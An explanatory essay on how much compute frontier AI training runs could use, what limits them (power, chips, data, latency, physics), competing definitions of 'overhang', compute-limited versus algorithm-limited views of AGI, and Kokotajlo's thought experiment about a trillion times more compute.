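Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of them were running. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, those 16 million could do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The article forecasts that capacity will grow two- or threefold in 2026, which would raise the figure to between 1 × 10²⁹ and 1.5 × 10²⁹.

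Nobody can currently do this. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the running total. Google owned about a quarter of the world's chips, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The pooled figure also leaves out the losses from training one model on chips of different designs on different continents. It is best read as an upper limit on what a wartime effort could do with existing hardware.

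| Training run | Compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Blackwell chips, 100 days | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Colossus 2, 100 days | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 trillion | 105 trillion |
| Colossus 2, nine months | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 trillion | 170 trillion |
| All chips running at the end of 2025, 100 days | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 20 trillion | 400 trillion |
| A run of 10²⁹ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |
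| A run of 10³⁵ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP | 29,000 trillion | 580,000 trillion |

### What a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take

Colossus 2 would need more than eight years to do 10²⁹ FLOP. To finish in nine months, a developer would need about 12 million H100-equivalents. The largest site that Epoch AI projects, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, enough for about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. Developers also can't keep making their runs longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth in compute could slow after 2027, when runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips.

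Text becomes scarce at about the same scale. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, enough for a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But much of that text is low quality, and if developers discard 80% of it, as in one of Epoch AI's illustrations, 100 trillion tokens remain. The 100,000-chip run needs half of those tokens, the 100-day run on Colossus 2 needs all of them, and a 10²⁹ FLOP run would have to go through them nearly six times.

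Developers who train smaller models on more text would run short of text sooner. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, 100 days on Colossus 2 would train a model with only 900 billion active parameters, but would use about 600 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web contains.

There are ways around this. Images and video might each add about as much data as text does. Models can also produce their own training data where checking an answer is easier than finding one. In programming, for example, a model can write many solutions and the developer keeps those that pass the tests. Epoch AI guesses that making data this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. It calls this estimate very speculative and notes that models trained too heavily on their own output may get worse.

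Power is a harder problem. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that those 15 million needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. At that rate, 12 million would need around 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected the biggest single campuses to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a developer would have to link several sites or wait for more efficient chips. Connecting power stations to the grid is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. By 2030 the power supply should cost only about 40% as much as the chips, but new transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new American power plants have recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

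Distance does not prevent several sites from training one model together. In each batch, the chips process separate shares of the text, then combine their corrections to the parameters before the next batch begins. Epoch AI considered a pessimistic case in which American data centres sit on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. The time light takes to travel through the fibre would add about 0.11 seconds to each update. That still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

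The volume of data the network must carry matters more. A single modern network switch would need about five seconds to pass on the corrections for a 16-trillion-parameter model, which would limit a training run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches in parallel raises that limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

A different delay occurs inside the network, because a model processes each batch one layer at a time and extra chips can't remove the wait between layers. Larger batches help up to a point, after which the extra text in each batch does little to improve the model. Epoch AI calls the resulting limit the latency wall.

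| Constraint | Largest run it would allow by 2030, in Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across linked American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Text, images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Taking these together, Epoch AI concluded in August 2024 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips as the second. The analysis deliberately left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, but most of the money has since become available. Epoch AI estimated total investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. But once the leading developers are using most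 of the world's chips, increasing training compute fourfold a year would require more than doubling that investment annually. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The 2030 figure is therefore plausible, but we can't assume that the same pace will continue into the 2030s.

### What physics allows

Physics sets a much higher limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, for example by resetting it to zero whatever it was before, must release a minimum amount of heat:

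minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin (27 °C),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature. One joule can therefore pay for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

A training run of 10³⁵ FLOP would use about 300 billion times as much compute as GPT-3's. If each FLOP erased a single bit, the run would need at least 2.9 × 10¹⁴ joules, which humanity uses in about 14 seconds. Sharma points out that a real FLOP flips many bits. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, the minimum would rise to about four hours of the world's energy use.

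Today's chips fall far short of this. Sharma takes 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic figure for 2026, after losses to memory, networking and cooling. At that efficiency, the run would use 10²³ joules, or about 160 years of the world's energy use. Finishing it in 100 days would take 580 times as much power as humanity consumes.

If the run instead used 1% of the world's energy for a year, chips would have to be about 16,000 times more efficient than today's. If each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, such chips would be within a factor of about 20 of Landauer's limit. The limit therefore allows a run of 10³⁵ FLOP, but a computer that could do it on 1% of the world's energy would be close to the maximum efficiency of ordinary, bit-erasing computers. The run would also need more than a thousand times the text on the indexed web and would be far beyond the latency wall of current designs.

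### Jones's overhang

An overhang is a situation in which a far more capable system is already affordable but nobody has built it. In his July 2020 essay *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones used the term for a period when people had for quite some time been able to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) but hadn't realised it.

Jones argued mainly from budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger. Jones also thought that GPT-3's compute had been expensive. The estimate implied a price of about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, while the cheapest suitable hardware could in theory deliver one for $25. With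 such savings, $1 billion might pay for a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger within months.

He went through the obstacles himself:

- OpenAI's own analysis predicted that its scaling laws would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute.
- GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and longer inputs were disproportionately expensive.
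- A model 1,000 times larger would want 10 trillion tokens of text, which he thought developers could find.
- Connecting 500,000 chips might be much harder than connecting 500.
- There might not be enough chips to buy.
- Competition might wipe out the profits, and running the model might cost $2 a page.

He gave too little weight to the supply of chips. By his own figures, GPT-3 used about 1% of the data-centre chips that Nvidia sold in a quarter, so a model 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's sales, and one 1,000 times larger would have taken two and a half years' worth.

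Nine months later, no one had announced a training run anywhere near 100 times as large as GPT-3's, and Jones called his essay "shrill". He had assumed that his alarm at GPT-3 was typical, but it was unusual. He still believed that far larger budgets were possible, but persuading the people who controlled them had been much harder than he expected. A commenter on the essay had predicted this, arguing that Google's researchers had the money but didn't believe that scaling worked.

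Jones was right that companies could afford to train much larger models, but they did so years later than he expected. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3. Llama 3.1 405B used about 130 times as much in 2024, and Grok 4 about 1,600 times as much in 2025. Grok 4 also used nearly 600 times the compute at which Jones feared the scaling laws might fail.

He had also described two possible outcomes at 1,000 times GPT-3. If the model was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work, investment would grow rapidly until the largest models took a substantial share of the world's output. If it wasn't, progress would slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvements. Neither happened quite as he described. People still dispute whether the models are that good, yet investment in AI has come close to 1% of world output.

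### Several ideas under one word

Jones's definition is one of several. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo "compute overhang"*, asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers, most commonly that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. He considers this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so the claim is uninformative until we specify the methods.

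Other people use the word for different gaps again:

- LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* means a situation in which new algorithms suddenly get far more out of existing computers.
- A commenter at AI Impacts means the gap between training and use. GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so whoever can train a model can also run a great many copies.
- A reply to Stein-Perlman adds the improvement that an AGI could make to its own algorithms without any more hardware.

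If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, there is no overhang in Jones's sense, because nobody could build AGI yet, but there could still be a huge one in LessWrong's sense, since the idea might run on chips that already exist. Evidence that companies could afford a bigger training run supports only the claim that they could make a bigger model.

Stein-Perlman's own proposal is to define overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. An advantage of this definition is that we can roughly measure it. Jones put the room for growth in 2020 at 100 to 1,000 times. In late 2026, nine months on Colossus 2 would give about 18 times Grok 4's compute. The true gap is probably smaller, because some unpublished runs are likely to be larger than Grok 4's.

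Companies could get more compute by taking over chips that now do other work, but not for long. Epoch AI imagines that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would have about 80% of the total, and from then on their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry's output.

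## The view that compute is the limit, and what follows from it

A larger training run brings AGI closer only if compute is what today's models lack. People who hold the compute-limited view believe that it is. Their argument has three steps:

1. With the methods fixed, a model's ability rises with its training compute.
2. Ability does not level off below AGI.
3. So some finite amount of compute is enough.

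Steady improvement from more compute does not guarantee that enough compute would produce AGI. For example, a test score might start at 40% and cover half the remaining distance to 80% with each tenfold increase in compute, going to 60%, 70%, 75% and so on. If AGI requires 75%, a thousand times more compute is enough, but if it requires 81%, no amount is enough because the score always stays below 80%. Someone who had seen only the rise from 40% to 60% couldn't tell which case they were in. Past scaling is therefore good evidence that more compute helps, but much weaker evidence about how far the improvement will go.

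### From cheap hardware to the scaling hypothesis

The oldest version of the view needs almost no theory of learning. According to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the roboticist Hans Moravec and other pioneers extrapolated the falling price of computation decades ago. They expected hardware cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human ones in the 2020s. Branwen judged in 2020 that these forecasts were holding up. But AGI also requires software to run on that hardware. When Branwen first became interested in AI in the 2000s, he thought such forecasts were like numerology because nobody had a general algorithm that improved simply by using more compute.

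GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Nobody had designed it to do this, and it differed from its predecessor mainly in being 117 times larger. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales and suits many kinds of problem, they can just train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

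He expects this from text prediction because the easy gains come first. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People get to about 0.7 bits. The remaining gap between a good model and a person comes from harder skills, such as remembering which characters in a story are dead, following people's motives and reasoning about causes.

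Memorising won't suffice either if the text is varied enough. A network can quickly learn a table of sums, but the table has to grow with every new sum in the data, while a rule for addition stays the same size and gets every sum right. With enough data and compute, the network therefore ends up learning the rule.

This is a good argument that a model which predicted text as well as a person would be intelligent, but it doesn't show that training will ever produce one. Branwen said the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might memorize facts and never learn to reason. He projected that a thousand times more compute would cut GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, which he thought was still short of human level, and he wrote that he didn't know what new abilities that would bring.

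Branwen contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On that view, researchers must invent the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece, with the mammalian brain as a guide. Each piece then scales, but compute mainly helps researchers find the pieces.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, explicitly assumes the strong version, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. In a footnote, he imagines that experts in 2020 receive the compute and then have roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run.

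That allowance makes the assumption easier to believe, because the experts can fix whatever breaks at the new scale. Without it, Davidson would be claiming that somebody could simply have made GPT-3 vastly larger. Five years is also a long time in this field. By 2025, actual researchers had corrected the balance between parameters and text and were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. But the allowance also means that "2020 methods" includes anything the experts would have discovered in those five years.

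### Effective compute

In Davidson's framework, better algorithms are purely a saving. They lower the compute requirement and add nothing that enough extra compute couldn't have bought. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. A new technique shifts the whole curve to the left, so each level of capability takes less compute. If the saving is tenfold, one FLOP now does the work of ten old ones:

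effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

Physical compute in turn depends on how much a dollar buys and how many dollars a developer spends, so Davidson writes

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The yearly growth rates of the three factors also multiply. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate growth of 1.5 times a year from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10.

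Davidson uses effective compute to estimate how long it would take to get from an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AGI. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of that earlier AI, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his simple model, with human investment alone, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. In his full model, AI does a growing share of the research, and the time falls to about five years. The median across his whole range of inputs is three years.

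The efficiency gain is the hardest factor to measure. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early attempt, in which Hernandez and Brown reimplemented 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Genewein and colleagues cite later estimates of a factor of 3 to 6 a year.

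The error bars are wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a rate of 5 times a year when measured against Meta's original LLaMA models, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10. Measured against Llama 2, the rate is 4, with an interval from 1 (no progress) to 10.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows only about 1.3-fold a year. His figure covers just the core learning algorithm and excludes the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He thinks other improvements to the core algorithm have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. The figure also excludes better training data, as well as reasoning, which he doesn't think can be expressed as an efficiency gain.

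As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithm and the data reduce the number of FLOPs needed, so his numbers imply that this number fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year without the data improvements and 1.7 with them.

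Byrnes suspects that some higher figures for algorithmic progress count the same gains twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year. When a company buys more chips, utilisation tends to fall, and engineers do clever work to restore it. If the company calls that work an algorithmic gain and also counts the extra chips, it counts part of the growth in compute twice. Byrnes has never trained a language model, as he points out, and Amodei knows far more about it.

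### A requirement of 10³² FLOP, six years on

Suppose AGI would have taken 10³² FLOP with the methods of 2020. The number is only an illustration. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years

requirement = 10³² ÷ gᵗ.

The table compares the result after six years with a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 Blackwell chips can do in 100 days. The last two columns show projections at the same rate of improvement.

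| Efficiency gain per year | Requirement in 2026 | Multiple of the 8 × 10²⁶ run | Time to close the gap if runs grow fourfold a year | Time to close it if runs stay the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 26,000 | 6 years | 39 years |
| 3 times | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 170 | 2 years | 5 years |
| 6 times | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.7 | 4 months | 7 months |

If the compute needed for AGI has fallen by a factor of 6 each year since 2020, 100 days on Colossus 2 would already be enough. If it has fallen by a factor of 3 each year, all the chips running at the end of 2025 would need most of a year, but the training run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030 would be enough. If the factor is only 1.3, the requirement is still about a hundred times larger than that 2030 run. People who agree on how much compute AGI would have needed in 2020 can therefore disagree on whether anyone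 can build it now.

Training compute has grown fourfold a year over the past decade, but limits on power, chips and money may slow that growth. If algorithmic efficiency improves by only a factor of 1.3 a year, a slowdown would matter a great deal, because nearly all the progress would have to come from larger training runs.

### What the view implies

If the compute-limited view is right, we can specify a model that would be AGI but can't build it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³² FLOP would train about 900 trillion parameters on 18,000 trillion tokens, about 37 times the text on the indexed web. Davidson's framework does not account for this lack of data because it models only software and compute, which he lists among its limitations.

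A finite requirement may also be so expensive that it seems impractical until somebody decides to pay for it. Branwen quotes Edward Teller's story about his fellow physicist Niels Bohr, who had said that nobody could make an atomic bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later visited Los Alamos, he told Teller that they had done just that.

The view alone doesn't determine a date either. Davidson used the same distribution of requirements as Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting model, but his median year for AGI was 2043 rather than 2053. His date was earlier because he allowed for more spending, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for the use of enormous amounts of compute to run models after training.

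The view also does not imply an overhang, even if AGI requires less compute than the feasible limit. If companies always trained the largest model they could, one of them would build AGI about as soon as it became possible. An overhang can develop only if funders hesitate, as they did after GPT-3, or if the compute required for AGI drops suddenly.

The view is also hard to refute, because whenever a model falls short, people who hold it can say that AGI needs more compute than they thought. An ability that does not improve while compute grows by several orders of magnitude would be better evidence against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, which might be an early example.

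### The algorithm-limited view

On the algorithm-limited view, existing methods lack an idea that no amount of compute can replace. Byrnes, who has worked this view out in unusual detail, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never be able to found a company and take it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects this to hold whatever developers add, including images, reinforcement learning and better harnesses.

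He cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. He describes the cortex, its folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with 100 million repeating units. The design must be fairly simple, since it fits in our genome, and people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

Byrnes also thinks the right method would need little compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on at most about one signal a second, and he allows one operation per signal, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, does nearly that much. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run AGI at human speed.

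Training would also take little compute. Byrnes points out that it takes about 20 years to raise a competent engineer. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses an even lower figure, a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022.

Byrnes expects AGI to need far less compute than most people on the compute-limited side do, but he denies that scaling will produce it. He thinks no amount of compute would be enough with existing methods, but that the right method would need only ordinary consumer hardware. If he is right, there is already a huge overhang in LessWrong's sense, which depends on a new algorithm.

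The brain shows that a more efficient method is possible, but present methods might still reach AGI by using more compute. Byrnes says that *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't argue for his claim that language models won't scale. He gives part of his reasoning in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, which argues that a model can't acquire people's ability to learn continually by imitating them, however much text it can take in at once.

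In 2023 he was less categorical. His biggest doubt about his hardware estimate was that researchers might miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it by brute force, which is roughly what the compute-limited side expects. He was confident that an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann would need new ideas, but he thought a massive language model might pass the easier test in a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. So at least part of his disagreement with the compute-limited side was about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI.

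Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could be close even if it needs a new idea. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they already have. The transformer is nine years old, so he puts the median wait for an equally important advance at nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. He adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the computers would already be built when the next idea arrived.

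The point about the computers is stronger than the nine-year estimate, which extrapolates from a single interval and assumes that AGI is only one such idea away. If Byrnes is right about how little compute is needed, implementing the new idea wouldn't require the data centres.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Dividing 10³² by a yearly rate assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in an enormous one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give evidence that the most important methods don't work like this. They treat the saving as a function of scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only

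C ÷ f(C).

The usual notion of effective compute treats f as a constant. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, the factor was about 77.

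At about 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023, the estimated gain is a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text to Chinchilla's multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else counted multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from the same inventions might be only a factor of 20.

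Genewein and colleagues say that efficiency has improved mostly through many small, cumulative changes. Gundlach and colleagues found that such changes improve efficiency less in combination than their separate gains suggest. The gains they measured one at a time multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a factor of only 7.9.

One effect on the worked example is that gains measured in ordinary runs may understate what the same methods would save in a much larger one. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 at 10²² FLOP, and that factor grows tenfold with every five orders of magnitude. At 10³² FLOP the factor is 10,000, so the requirement falls to 10²⁸ FLOP, rather than the 10³⁰ that a constant factor of 100 would give.

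The other is that a yearly rate can be high even when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of increasingly large models, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. But they stay twice as efficient as a standard transformer throughout, so measured against that baseline the growth is zero. A forecaster who estimates the compute requirement with 2026 methods and then divides it by three every year may be counting gains that won't happen.

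Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much past progress depended on bigger runs. By its figures, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The difference between the two cases matters more here than the exact figures, which are higher than those in the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper.

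"The compute needed with 2020 methods" may therefore have no single value, because the methods of 2020 were not a fully specified recipe. A fully specified recipe would have one, even if it were infinite. Developers in 2020 were following Kaplan's rule, which performs about as well as Chinchilla's at 10²⁰ FLOP but needs at least ten times as much compute for the same performance at the scale of the largest recent runs. If 2020 methods are taken literally to include that mistake, they would waste a great deal of compute at 10³² FLOP. Davidson's experts would presumably have noticed the mistake within their few years of experiments. But what they noticed would depend on how much compute they had to experiment with, so we can't specify the methods without first specifying the amount of compute.

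The size of the effect is uncertain. None of Gundlach and colleagues' networks had more than 30 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. Few people have tried to find the best way to scale an LSTM, either. *A Rosetta Stone* also raises the possibility that efficiency might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but there was too little data to test it. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce the successes, but nobody has measured this cleanly.

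If the pattern holds, it also makes a missing idea harder to distinguish from missing compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments and help only in large ones. Byrnes expects the decisive idea to come from researchers who experiment with toy models. If the benefit of that idea depends on scale, as the transformer's did, one of them could test it on a small machine, see little improvement and discard it.

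## What a trillion times more compute could build

One way to argue about the compute requirement is to fix an enormous amount of compute and ask what people could build with it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, did this with a trillion times more compute than developers had in 2020. ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude.)

In his story, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers then have until the end of 2020 to use the extra compute, with only the ideas they actually had in those years. GPT-3 and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, each took about 10²³ FLOP to train. In the story, projects like these get 10³⁵ FLOP, and an ordinary academic experiment gets 10³² instead of 10²⁰.

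### The five designs

OmegaStar would be AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters. AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth of a honeybee's synapse count, while OmegaStar would have about as many as a human brain has synapses. Kokotajlo estimates that it would need at most 10³⁰ FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft, because larger networks seem to need less practice. It would also train on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, switching between them so that it didn't forget one while learning another. He hopes it would learn skills that work across many games. With the rest of the budget, it would learn to predict text, images and video, and talk to billions of people online.

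Amp(GPT-7), with "Amp" short for amplification, starts as a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ tokens of text, audio and video. Users write a library of prompts that act as functions, each making the model do one job, such as breaking up a vague question or searching the web. The model then learns to use these functions and to write new ones. Kokotajlo calls a large set of functions that call each other a bureaucracy. For example, a function that writes articles might call one that checks facts, which calls one that searches the web. The most elaborate bureaucracies would be agents that write notes to themselves, make plans and carry them out. Finally, 50,000 bureaucracies would compete over 50,000 generations, with the best ones reproducing.

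Much of the bureaucracy already exists in 2026 harnesses, which run models trained with less than 10²⁸ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10³⁵. The training data is a bigger problem, because 10¹⁷ tokens is 200 times as much text as the indexed web contains.

Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is for people who think that neural networks lack some essential ingredient. It would evolve creatures in a planet-sized virtual world to find that ingredient. Ajeya Cotra, who built the Bio Anchors forecast, estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, so this project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which might save one or two orders of magnitude. The designers could also reduce the food that big brains require, let parents pass on what they have learned, and reward puzzle-solving with food. He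 compares this to dog breeding, which changes animals far faster than natural selection does. He doesn't estimate how much these other shortcuts would save, though they would have to supply the remaining four or five orders of magnitude.

Skunkworks would use the compute for engineering. NASA has flown antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm, which generates designs, simulates them and alters the best ones. A pair of these antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair the contractor designed, and took less labour to design and build. Skunkworks would make such simulations a million times more detailed and test 1,000 variants over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo thinks this might produce nanomachines or new weapons, though he isn't sure. A commenter who works in aerospace replied that engineers often lack experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity,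 and that faster computers wouldn't supply it.

Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain. Current scans miss most of the detail, so the project would fill in the rest at random, within biological limits, and run the result for a simulated year. The neurons follow the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed description of how a nerve cell fires. Simulating each neuron this way takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second. The first brains would probably produce gibberish. The project would then vary the wiring and the rules over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each.

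| Design | Main calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar's games | 10³⁰ FLOP × 30,000 games | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| GPT-7's training | 6 × 10¹⁷ parameters × 10¹⁷ tokens | 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Evolving the bureaucracies | 50,000 × 50,000 × 10⁸ calls × 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP |
| Crystal Nights | 10⁴¹ FLOP ÷ 10⁶ in hoped-for savings | 10³⁵ FLOP |
| Skunkworks | 10⁶ times the detail × 1,000 variants × 1,000 generations | 10¹² times an ordinary simulation |
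| Neuromorph | 10²⁵ FLOP per brain-year × 100,000 × 100,000 | 10³⁵ FLOP |

The compute estimate for evolving the bureaucracies is too low. A commenter noticed that it assumes one token per call to GPT-7, when a useful call might take hundreds or thousands. The commenter also pointed out that running a model takes only two of the six FLOP per parameter, since the other four are for training. With both corrections and 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, or 500 times the budget. A smaller search would still fit, but nobody knows how large it has to be.

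### Kokotajlo's answer

Kokotajlo estimated a 90% chance that one of these projects, or something else built with the same compute, would produce transformative AI within the five years. He would have said 99% if he had relied only on his own reasoning, because he couldn't think of a plausible way for all five designs to fail.

He also polled his readers. He had expected many of them to answer 10%, 20% or 50%, but nearly all agreed with him. But they had just read his case for the designs, and people who choose to answer such a poll are not a fair sample of experts. Some people he talked to gave lower figures, and he lowered his own to 80%. One researcher said 70% and worried mainly about whether people could adapt their algorithms to the extra compute quickly enough. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the risk of power-seeking AI, said 65%. Cotra's published forecast implied about 50%.

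None of these figures is a probability of AGI. Skunkworks could transform the world by designing new machines even if it couldn't hold a conversation, and Kokotajlo would count that as a success.

### From 10³⁵ FLOP to a date

The thought experiment doesn't assume that anyone will have a trillion times more compute soon. *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* read it that way, and Kokotajlo objected. He was working within Cotra's method, which has two steps. The forecaster first assigns a probability to each possible compute requirement, given the methods of 2020, and then estimates when developers will reach each level as chips get cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms improve.

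In Cotra's forecast, the median requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP and the median date was soon after 2050. Suppose somebody accepts everything else in the forecast but thinks 10³⁵ FLOP has an 80% chance of being enough. If they keep the shape of the distribution below 10³⁵, every probability there rises by the same factor:

0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6

Cotra gave transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by a little after 2040. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives 48%, or almost half, so the median date becomes about ten years earlier.

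Kokotajlo also argues against concentrating all the probability just below 10³⁵. Someone who put 80% on the first twelve orders of magnitude but less than 20% on the first six would have more than 60% between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵, or over ten percentage points per order, and only 20% on everything above 10³⁵. That distribution implies remarkably precise knowledge of where the requirement lies. Spreading the 80% evenly would put 40% on the first six orders, and Kokotajlo thinks they should get at least 25%. Their share matters because six orders of magnitude above the 2020 level is 10²⁹ FLOP, about half the compute of the training run that Epoch AI expects to be possible by 2030.

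Critics replied that showing how to do something with a trillion dollars doesn't suggest that a million would be enough. Kokotajlo answered that if you have no idea how much steel a new bridge will need, and then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, you can rule out the larger guesses. All the smaller guesses then become more likely, including the very small ones.

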